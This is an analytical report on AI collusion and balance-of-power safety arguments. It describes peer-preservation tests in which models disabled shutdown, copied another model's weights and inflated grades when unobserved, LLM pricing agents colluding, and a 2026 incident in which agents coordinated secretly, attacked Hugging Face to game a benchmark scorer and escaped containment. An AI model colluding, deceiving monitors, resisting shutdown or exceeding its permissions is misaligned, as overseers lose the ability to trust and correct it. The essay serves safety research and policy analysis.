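|---|---|---|
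| A keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by reporting, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if B reports. The same is true for B, so both report and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept quiet. People who rely on AI systems to watch one another want the systems to be in this position.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program to choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code first. A player could submit a program that keeps quiet if the other program is identical to it and otherwise reports. If both players submit this program, both get 3. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then report and the player who switched would get 1 at most. Tennenholtz called this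 a *program equilibrium*.

His program is brittle, since one extra space in a copy would make the two report each other. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and four co-authors described a sturdier one, FairBot, which keeps quiet only if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will keep quiet toward it. Two FairBots keep quiet toward each other instead of waiting forever, even if different people wrote them in different ways. If there were a proof that both keep quiet, each would find it and keep quiet, so the statement would be true. The programs can therefore prove that if "both keep quiet" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof and keeps quiet.

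FairBot never ends up with 0 as long as its logic is sound, because it keeps quiet only after proving that the other program will too. It also keeps quiet with a program that always keeps quiet, so it misses a payoff of 5. The 2014 paper also includes PrudentBot, which keeps quiet with FairBot and with copies of itself but betrays programs that always keep quiet.

These results prove that cooperation is possible, which is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that it is the likely outcome. Two programs that always report are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. For AI systems, the developer chooses the program at first, and would hardly pick one that keeps quiet.

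### Whether trained models meet the assumptions

The theory assumes that each side can read the other's exact code, knows that this code is the one running, and can prove how it will behave. Today's neural networks fit these assumptions poorly. A closed model's parameters are secret, and an open-weight model's are billions of numbers that nobody can use to prove what the model will do. In his own list, Yudkowsky calls them "giant inscrutable matrices". A proof would also have to cover the model's instructions, memory and tools, since they affect its behavior.

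He expects systems to reason about "probability distributions" over each other's code, which amounts to making well-informed guesses, so his claim does not require proof. The payoffs above determine how accurate the guesses would have to be. Suppose that B guesses what A will do and does the same, and that it guesses correctly with probability *q*. If A keeps quiet, it gets 3*q* on average. If A reports, it gets 1 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. A does better on average by keeping quiet when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. The same calculation applies to B if A copies what it guesses B will do.

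So collusion can make sense without near certainty. But people can raise the reward for exposing a partner who keeps quiet. If it rises from 5 to 20, the guesses have to be right about 91 percent of the time for collusion to be worthwhile.

Copies of one model could collude more easily, since each can expect the others to share its inclinations. Systems that cannot predict each other could write a short program that both can read, such as one that releases a payment when a file arrives. That would work only for promises a simple program can check, and it could not check a promise never to tell one's owner about the deal.

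### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding by setting them up in the right way. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates a section of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he contrasts the conditions that help collusion with those that disrupt it.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
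| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| They can communicate freely | Messages pass only through narrow channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see the results | Each acts once and sees little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

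Drexler argues that careful engineers would choose conditions that make collusion harder anyway. A company that wanted a good plan would ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for faults in them. For stable results, it would use fixed versions of each system that start every question afresh. A system proposing a dishonest plan would then have to rely on critics it had never dealt with to stay silent, and any one of them could expose it.

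If an AI system acts only once, others can't threaten to retaliate against it later, and that threat is often what holds human conspiracies together. Using more critics also makes collusion less likely. If each critic independently had a 90 percent chance of going along with a dishonest plan, all members of a panel of five would do so 59 percent of the time, but all members of a panel of 20 would do so only 12 percent of the time. If the critics were copies of one model that always decided alike, the chance would stay at 90 percent regardless of their number. Drexler accepts that people should treat several copies as a single source of information.

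When Drexler posted the argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky commented that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to expect people to make them betray one another. He said each could imagine a range of minds the others might have, and cooperate if enough of those minds would cooperate in return. Another reader objected that AI systems with unrelated goals would have no more reason to trust one another than to trust people. Yudkowsky replied that their cooperation would depend on predicting one another's thinking, and that people could not do this well enough to join in.

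Drexler asked for something closer to a theorem. He was attacking the claim that collusion is inevitable, so he needed only to show that some arrangements prevent it. Examples of arrangements that fail would not refute him. Yudkowsky said he did not expect a formal proof, and accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate. He asked how anyone could use weak systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems good at engineering and planning could help people build defenses in advance, with far more resources than any later attacker would have. Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering task, because systems that spy on one another have to think about minds and deception.

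Drexler makes the stronger argument in this exchange about systems not far above human ability, and Yudkowsky nearly concedes this. Neither could settle what much more capable systems would do. But Drexler's argument gives less support to a balance of power than it might seem to, because he describes a set of question-answering systems whose builder controls what each one sees. The personal agents that Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have would remember past dealings, meet repeatedly and talk freely over the internet, and many would be built from the same few models. Those are mostly the conditions in the left-hand column.

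### Pricing experiments

Simulated markets provide the most controlled evidence on whether AI systems cooperate when nobody asks them to. Sara Fish and colleagues began this line of work by having language models set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they were testing whether the agents would price above the competitive level without being told to collude. Their GPT-4 agents did so quickly, without communicating, and wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars.

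Lin and colleagues ran another experiment in which two model-run firms each sold two products and could not communicate. The firms divided the market between them, a result that *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several conditions much like Drexler's. They had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 compete on price. They told some agents, which they call patient, to care about long-run profit and others to care about immediate profit.

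| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Adding enough competitors broke up the collusion, although three agents did better than two. Different aims and unequal information also weakened it, as Drexler would expect. A difference in model size barely mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. By the same logic, a weaker AI system might follow a stronger one instead of restraining it.

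These agents were all built on one family of models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from four developers into a market with four sellers. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximize the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. If all four charged 2.05, each earned 0.20 a round. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 earned 0.34 and reduced the others' earnings to 0.08 each, so the incentive to undercut was strong.

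Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit above the competitive level that sellers captured. Groups of four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of it, and groups of four Gemini sellers captured 72 percent. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above even the most profitable level and never settled.

Overall, collusion was not significantly lower in markets that mixed models than in markets with one model. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the mixed market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from rival companies colluded about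 as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion in that study, but external enforcement did.

This is direct evidence that models from rival developers can cooperate without exchanging messages, so it is more useful here than any experiment with copies. It is weaker evidence that they would betray the people they serve, because an agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, at the expense of customers. The sellers could also see one another's past prices and met for 200 rounds, so they could punish anyone who undercut them. A system deciding once whether to report a dangerous plan would be in a very different position. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might collude more or less.

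### Whether models protect one another

A monitor that covers up for another AI would be a more direct threat to a balance of power. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested for this in 2026 and called the behavior *peer-preservation*. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports it in all eight models tested, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. The models put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes and copied another model's parameters to save it.

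In one of the scenarios, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. In other tests, a model had to grade a second model's work. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention protecting the other model. The models learned of their relationship with it from documents in the test environment.

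The protected model gave nothing in return, so these tests do not show AI systems making deals with each other. The models might have been imitating stories about loyalty or avoiding an irreversible act. When a model is used as a monitor, its motive matters less than the fact that its report is false. But the researchers wrote the documents that gave the models a relationship with their peer, and a model may be more honest when it checks the work of a model it has no relationship with. The research agents that Lynch and colleagues tested mostly told their team when they interfered on another AI's behalf.

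### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated against the wishes of the people running them, during an experiment that wasn't designed to test for collusion. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

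OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examine the records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At the height of the attack, over 90 percent of the agents active on the shared message board took part.

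The agents mostly seem to have wanted a passing grade. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and many of the agents had such a task. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The agents wrongly thought the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating. They could have passed by handing in answers they had already found by cheating.

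Free riding, which has broken up many human coalitions, hardly appeared. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Cooperation was far from perfect, since agents ignored one another's requests to wait and sometimes posted under the wrong name. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Requests and promises were enough for the agents to cooperate without reading one another's code.

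A few agents objected. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. Some reasoned that it was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

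About 95 percent of the agents came from a single research model, and nearly all the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main one as a prototype the company did not intend to release. Cooperation among copies of one model is much weaker evidence of collusion than cooperation among rivals would be. These copies had the same training and nearly the same aim, and one agent's passing grade did not hurt the others, so they did not face a prisoner's dilemma. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain part of their behavior.

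The incident is consistent with Drexler's table, since the agents were alike, dealt with one another for days and had no reward for exposing anyone. But it casts doubt on his confidence that engineers can keep systems in the right-hand column, because OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents and failed. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI traced the behavior back to its research environment in May, more than two months before the incident, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

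The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, analyze most of it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but wrote that it might have lied without their noticing. A rival developer's model would have been a more independent reader, unless it shared the tendency to protect other AI systems that all eight models showed in the peer-preservation tests.

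## Whether a well-behaved majority can match a rogue minority

Even if nearly all AI systems do what people want and the few misaligned ones fail to recruit any others, the loyal majority must be about as good as the rogue minority at gaining and keeping power. Otherwise, the minority could grow until it controlled everything. A short mathematical argument suggests that the majority should be able to match the minority. Most of the debate is about where the argument's assumptions fail in the real world.

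### The symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* describes a contest over a fixed prize. Each player chooses an action, and everyone's actions together determine how the prize is shared. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The rules are symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would swap shares. Suppose one of 100 equally strong players is a misaligned AI and the other 99 are groups of people.

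Each of the 99 groups can choose its action by the same method as the AI. Nothing then distinguishes the groups from the AI, so each of the 100 players expects 1 percent of the prize, and the 99 groups together expect 99 percent. This holds whatever the players don't know about the world, because any fact that favors the AI's method also favors the groups using it. In general, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, for any whole number *k* above 1.

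Taylor noticed that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The result still holds, because the 99 groups don't need a shared secret plan. Each group only has to keep its own plan secret, and each is as small as the AI.

The guarantee is about average outcomes, so it does not rule out takeover. In a winner-take-all contest, people would still expect 99 percent of the prize, but the AI would have a 1 percent chance of ruling the world.

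The guarantee is also weaker for modest majorities, which can lose when the rules penalize the more common choice, though this hardly matters at 99 to 1. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two allies who always pick different colors will beat the other three. If those three split two to one, the larger group pays $3 and the smaller group's two members get $1.50 each, so the allies gain 50 cents between them. If the three all pick the same color, they lose $3 between them.

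Taylor's own caveat is more serious. People need to know something about a strategy to copy it, and the best way to gain resources depends on where you start. An AI inside a data center would gain power differently from a government with an army. So people would have to copy the AI's way of turning its situation into resources, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do that.

### What Christiano assumed

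Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the premise needed to apply the argument outside mathematics. The premise is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could start at once.

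The name comes from game theory, and the "stealing" is hypothetical. The assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, so nobody has to watch the rival and copy its moves.

A well-behaved majority could plausibly match a rogue minority because money, computing power and allies help with almost any goal. An aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and use the profits for different goals. Some strategies favor the majority, such as working mainly with others who share your values, which anyone can do but which helps more when those values are common.

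Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough for people to act as if it were and then look for ways it could fail. He also points out that the symmetry argument leaves out a large majority's option to stop the minority from doing something bad instead of competing with it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the discussion under Christiano's post that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and did not fight one another would probably keep their 99 percent. He was less sure how the world would reach that position. He usually worried about cases in which people failed to align their AI systems and deployed them anyway, where he expected the misaligned systems to get most of the resources. Correlated misalignment could produce that outcome even if every developer tried to avoid it.

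### Strategies that people might not be able to copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers unsolved alignment the most important. For example, if every sufficiently smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would work very well for someone who wanted paperclips but would be terrible for everyone else.

Persuasion may also favor some goals over others. For example, Christiano suggests that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. A group with the simple ideology could then grow by persuasion in a way that other groups could not copy. He thinks this could matter before AI is very powerful, since people can already do the persuading themselves. He doesn't regard every such change in values as a loss, because people's present values also came from argument. But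 he would not be reassured by a change that came from searching through millions of arguments for one that happened to work.

#### Threats

A minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. Taylor's contest leaves out such threats because the shares always add up to 1 and no player can shrink the prize.

Suppose the majority has 99 units and the minority has 1, and the minority threatens to destroy all 100 unless they are split evenly. If the majority refuses, and the minority carries out the threat with probability *p*, the majority can expect 99(1 − *p*) units. If it agrees, it keeps 50, so agreeing looks better once *p* is above about 50 percent. If the minority demands only enough to bring its total to 10 units, agreeing looks better once *p* is above about 9 percent. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it would lose 99 units and the minority only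 1.

This calculation leaves out later demands. A majority that gives in once shows that threats work, so it has good reason to establish in advance that it will never give in, or to make sure nobody can carry out such a threat. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal.

#### Coalitions with explicit goals

Some AI systems may have goals that they can write down precisely. Two such systems could agree on an exact compromise and then act as one, for example by building a common successor. People who want flexible influence would find this harder because they must agree on who will control any gains before they know how they want to use them. A few misaligned systems with 1 percent of resources might therefore form a very efficient coalition, while the people who hold the other 99 percent might be unable to form 99 coalitions that are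 equally efficient.

Christiano thinks people have decent solutions to this coordination problem. For example, ten groups with 1 percent of resources each could hold a lottery in which the winner controls all 10 percent. Each group's expected share would still be 1 percent, and the groups would not have to agree on anything else. He also suggests dividing the proceeds equally, or letting members vote to forbid certain uses. I doubt many governments would enter the lottery, since nine of the ten would end up with nothing, but the other two arrangements are ordinary. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who raised this problem, was less confident than Christiano that coordination would be easy, even in the long run.

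#### Caring less about the future

In Christiano's example, a misaligned AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and uses all of it to influence the future. People have 99 percent but use only a tenth of it this way, because they spend most of what they have on living. The AI's share of the influence is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent, which he rounds to 10.

He calls this a one-time advantage and says the majority could win some of it back, for instance by taxing savers. Whether the advantage is one-time depends on how people save. If they put a tenth of their resources into a fund and leave it untouched, the fund grows as fast as the AI's resources, and the AI stays at about 9 percent. If they instead save a tenth of their income each year, and resources earn 10 percent a year, the AI's holdings grow by 10 percent each year and people's by 1 percent. The AI starts with 1 percent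 of the total, has about 23 percent after 40 years, and passes half after 54. If resources doubled every year, it would pass half within eight years.

Those growth rates are invented, and people would presumably notice and raise taxes. But the example shows that a majority can lose without any conflict, by consuming more than its rival. Dai thought Christiano had passed over the problem too quickly, because even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

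### Can an obedient AI plan as far ahead as a rogue one?

Dai's main objection was about the kind of aligned AI that Christiano hoped to build, which would follow its user's short-term wishes and leave long-term planning to the user. People are bad at long-term planning. They might not recognize that some technology or position would be valuable in ten years, and an AI that deferred to their judgment would go along with the mistake.

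He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may be able to see that your opponent is getting the better position, but your only option is to hand every move to an AI of your own that plays to win.

Christiano replied that he meant broader wishes than "start a car company", such as telling an AI to make money while making sure that its user stays in control of the company and its profits, or to acquire influence that the user can direct later. The AI would look for good strategies just as a misaligned AI would. If its user understood that other systems were gathering more useful resources, the user would want it to gather them too.

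Dai pointed out that some of Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the vague term "short-term preferences" had two meanings, a narrow one that made the AI sound safe and a broad one that made it sound competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow wishes belonged to one step in training, not to the finished system, though he admitted that he had used the terms inconsistently in one post. Christiano then ran out of time for the discussion, and they never settled it.

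I think Dai's suspicion still holds despite the reply. An AI with broad instructions to gain influence for its owner can match a rogue system better than one that only schedules appointments, but it is also much harder for its owner to check. Its behavior would look a lot like a rogue system's until the owner tried to use the influence. People can make their AI systems more competitive by supervising them less, but they need good evidence that the systems are aligned first.

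A rogue system might instead hide while it prepares a single attack that nobody can block. The majority has far more resources and could destroy the system first, but only if it knew the system existed. Christiano's assumption still holds literally, because people could also hide and prepare attacks. If all 99 groups did this, each would be as well placed as the AI, and the world would contain 100 hidden attackers instead of one. Most people would rather search for hidden systems, but having the same options as the AI does not guarantee that they would find them in time.

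### Carlsmith on competition between values

Even perfectly aligned AI systems might lose because of what their owners care about, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" The talk sets aside any disadvantage that comes from having to align AI and asks whether good values would themselves be a disadvantage.

Carlsmith separates handicaps that come from values from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. Two countries building up their arsenals would both prefer smaller ones, so both would gain from an agreement, and better technology may help them keep it. He is fairly optimistic about such cases. A handicap that comes from values is harder to remove because the side with the advantage has no reason to give it up.

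His extreme example is a "locust", a system that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up most of a galaxy would let a system reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy and an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips would both refuse, so they could agree not to burn it. Neither could make that agreement with a locust, because it wants to burn things. Milder cases don't require strange goals, since a system that never checks whether its plan causes suffering may act sooner than one that does.

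Carlsmith admitted when questioned that the example is a little unfair, since he could pick whichever values would do best against good ones. The size of the danger also depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk gave defense about an 80 percent chance of winning there, and so thought ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He thinks the best futures would need much restraint on competition, and he finds the power needed to impose it frightening.

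Carlsmith's argument is about the very long run, so it is little help in judging whether a rogue system would succeed in the next few years. It does weaken the idea that once people have aligned AI, competition among its owners will solve the remaining problems. He expects a steady pressure toward valuing power for its own sake, which would affect ordinary companies and states long before anything resembled a locust.

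### Barak's conditions

Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that people could live with some bad AI systems, because the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world if someone had transported it 200 years into the past, but today it is poor and isolated. He likewise thinks a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but one among many might not.

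As a first approximation, he treats intelligence as something people get from computing power. Some of the world's compute goes to attackers, some to defenders, and some to neutral uses such as making money. Order survives today because the resources that go into policing and defense far exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. More intelligence helps both sides, so he expects order to survive as long as the defenders' share of compute stays far larger than the attackers'.

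Barak's later essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* states two conditions for managing a world with some bad AI systems:

1. The vast majority of inference compute runs AI systems that are faithful and obedient to responsible actors.
2. People do the work needed to tilt the offense-defense balance toward defenders.

Barak calls a system obedient if it follows its instructions and the rules it is given, including their intent, and has no other goal. A faithful system accurately reports its reasoning and actions whenever people ask or inspect it. Neither has to love humanity or be incapable of harm, so the first condition fails if the people giving the orders are not responsible. Barak expects obedient systems to use most of the world's inference compute for years or decades, because customers will want them.

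For the second condition, he thinks the order in which people develop technologies matters. If they use AI to improve vaccine production and computer security first, they will be better prepared when someone uses it to attack. He suggests asking whether any new application would make the world more stable if everyone had it, including adversaries.

Barak does not claim that people will meet these conditions by default. He worries less about a complete failure to align AI than about partial success, in which systems seem good enough to deploy and their flaws appear too late. He also worries that a company with no close rival would keep its best models for internal research, where they would improve without contact with the outside world.

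North Korea is a less comforting example than he intends. It has a tiny share of world resources, but its weapons are a large part of why stronger countries leave its government in place. This minority has gained more than its share by being able to threaten destruction.

His first condition is also harder to check than it sounds. Adding up the compute that responsible companies own would not be enough, because OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

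### How large a majority is large enough?

In the online discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Barak that "winning a war against a rogue AI seems potentially doable", even if the rogue system were substantially more capable than people. But he said this depends heavily on which AI systems the defenders can use, because their own might be misaligned. He guessed that defense would not be at much of a disadvantage once technology had advanced as far as it can, though it might require extremely costly precautions.

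They disagreed about the period before that. Barak argued that if 50 expert biologists were trying to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 equally able ones were preparing for it, the defenders would have a good chance. Greenblatt thought that for some kinds of biological attack, even 5,000 defenders might not prevent the deaths of 30 percent of people. He thought that for some period of technological development, defending against an attack meant to kill 90 percent would probably take more than 10 times the attackers' effort, and plausibly much more than 100 times.

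Barak's division of compute shows what those ratios would mean. The table gives the largest share of the world's compute that attackers could have without getting through, if each unit of compute used for attack takes a fixed number of units of defense to stop.

| Defense needed per unit of attack | If everyone else defends | If a tenth of everyone else's compute defends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 9% |
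| 10 units | 9% | 1% |
| 100 units | 1% | 0.1% |

Most compute will presumably be doing ordinary work when an attack begins, so the right-hand column is more realistic unless defenders can redirect that compute quickly. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a rogue system with 1 percent of the world's compute would be about ten times too strong for the defenders. A 99 percent majority could therefore be very safe or badly outmatched, depending on the assumptions, and nobody has measured the ratio for the attacks that matter most.

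Barak would object that the ratio is not fixed, because attacks get harder as they get larger. He expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve, in which causing some harm is fairly easy and killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. He guessed that killing 99 percent of people would take at least 10 times the effort of killing 90 percent, while Greenblatt guessed about twice the effort. Greenblatt also pointed out that a rogue system would not have to kill everyone. If it had 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95 percent of everyone else's, it would own about two-thirds of what was left and could outgrow the survivors.

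Another reader expected AI to compress a century of technological progress into about five years, and doubted that defenders would be ready for every dangerous invention in time. Barak took this to mean that defense would be infinitely harder than attack. The reader replied that a finite difficulty can still be too great, since people in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid even though stopping one is possible in principle.

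Another objection concerned Barak's first condition. One reader agreed that the world would probably be fine if many projects had superintelligent systems and most of those systems were aligned at any given time. But this reader expected power to be much more concentrated, and thought the most capable systems would usually be misaligned, because companies that worked to align theirs would progress more slowly. Barak replied that customers need AI systems that do what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to spend more on alignment.

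Like Zuckerberg's argument from mass adoption, that reply works much better for systems that misbehave openly. The reader pointed out that a system hiding its aims would seem very useful until it was too late. A company choosing between two equally helpful models would have no commercial reason to prefer the one without hidden aims.

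## The limits that aligned defenders accept and rogue systems do not

An AI system that hunts a rogue one may be just as capable and have a hundred times the computing power, but be unable to use most of that power because it has to obey the law, wait for people to approve its actions and avoid hurting bystanders. The strategy-stealing assumption is only that people have an equally good strategy available, which is little help if they would never allow its use.

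Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do roughly whatever people can) would in many scenarios fail to stop out-of-control ones. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he expands on the first step of this argument. He expects some people to build dangerous systems even if alignment has an easy technical solution. An inventor who badly wants better solar cells may decide that the best way to get them is an AI that badly wants them too. Other people will think it unethical to make AI systems with no aspirations of their own, or trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or just want to see what happens. If such a system wants its goal more than it wants to obey, and is capable enough, Byrnes expects it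 to escape human control, so out-of-control systems would exist alongside supervised ones.

Byrnes gives several reasons why supervised AGIs would often lose to rogue ones. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act, and defenders may lack resources. Defenders may also need to prevent bad AGIs from existing at all. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, and he considers extreme preventive measures that he thinks people are unlikely to take. He leans pessimistic about human survival. He accepts that reasonable people can disagree, but he does not think anyone who considered the question carefully could put the risk of an AI takeover as low as 1 percent.

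Byrnes answers LeCun in *Munk AI debate* (2023) by pointing out that good people cannot use powerful good AIs to stop bad ones if nobody knows how to make a powerful good one. The limits below would remain even if somebody knew how.

### Who may lawfully stop an AI system

A rogue system can copy itself onto any server it breaks into and use stolen money to hire help. An aligned system acts for people or companies who are legally responsible for it, so in practice it has to obey the law. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, suggest that the good AI in LeCun's argument may therefore have no legal right to stop the bad one. They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take.

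| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | Few legal options outside those systems |
| Police | Use wider powers than a company | Can act only after a crime, and only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Act against foreign systems | Must follow the law of war, normally cannot act against its own citizens, and risks escalation |
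| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a conflict |
| Sovereign, an AI that runs a state or closely advises its leader | Take any action the constitution permits | People may not accept it |

What a defender may do depends largely on whether the rogue system's owner agrees to the intervention. An owner who has lost control of a system would usually want help and so give the defender permission to act. But some owners might want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, and others might not believe that it is a threat. In those cases, Barten and Martin think, perhaps only the police could act, and only if the system was breaking the law. They assume that every AI system has a human owner who is responsible for it.

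Barten and Martin's most awkward case is a system that never breaks a law. It might gain control through persuasion and purchases, and the police would never have grounds to intervene. They conclude that nobody could stop it, which is a little too strong. Courts can break up monopolies even when no one has committed a crime, regulators can withdraw licenses, and legislators can pass a new law once they see what is happening. Barten and Martin accept that governments with enough political support can already block AI projects before release. They also think aligned systems could lawfully strengthen a society's defenses, making a takeover harder. But these measures take time, and a persuasive system could lobby against them.

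Governments sometimes act on private machines without the owners' consent. In 2021, for example, the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft's email software, about six weeks after Microsoft had made the attacks public.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents launched their main attack on Hugging Face from a machine that belonged to a customer of another company, Modal, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face could clean up its own servers, but it would have needed help from others to shut down that machine lawfully. It also could not ask the agents' owner to stop them, because it did not know who the owner was. The attack ran from July 9 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Over the following weekend, OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own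 agent had escaped, and the company said so publicly on July 21.

Legislators could give defensive AI wider powers, but Barten and Martin warn that such rules might threaten people or make their lives worse. A defender that ignored the law could provoke a backlash, and Barten and Martin imagine one so severe that the defender would itself have to take over the world to continue.

### Waiting for a person to decide

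Suppose an attack takes one hour. The defender's AI notices it after 5 minutes and asks for permission to respond, a person takes four hours to decide, and the response takes 5 minutes to carry out. The defender finishes at minute 250, more than three hours after the attack ends. For the defender to finish in time, the person would have to decide in less than 50 minutes.

The owner could instead approve some responses in advance, so that the AI can start them at minute 6.

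| Response approved in advance | Effect on the attack | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the suspicious account to a fifth of its speed | The remaining 54 minutes of work take 270, so the attack would finish at minute 276 | One user has a slow afternoon |
| Disconnect the affected machine | Stops the attack if it has not spread | One service goes down |
| Cancel all passwords and access keys | Stops an attacker that relies on stolen ones | Staff cannot work |
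| Disconnect the whole network | Almost certainly stops the attack | The company shuts itself down |
| Break into the machine the attack comes from | May stop it at the source | The company has probably committed a crime |

Slowing the account does not stop the attack, but it gives the person enough time to decide, with 26 minutes to spare. This works only if the AI has detected every account the attacker is using.

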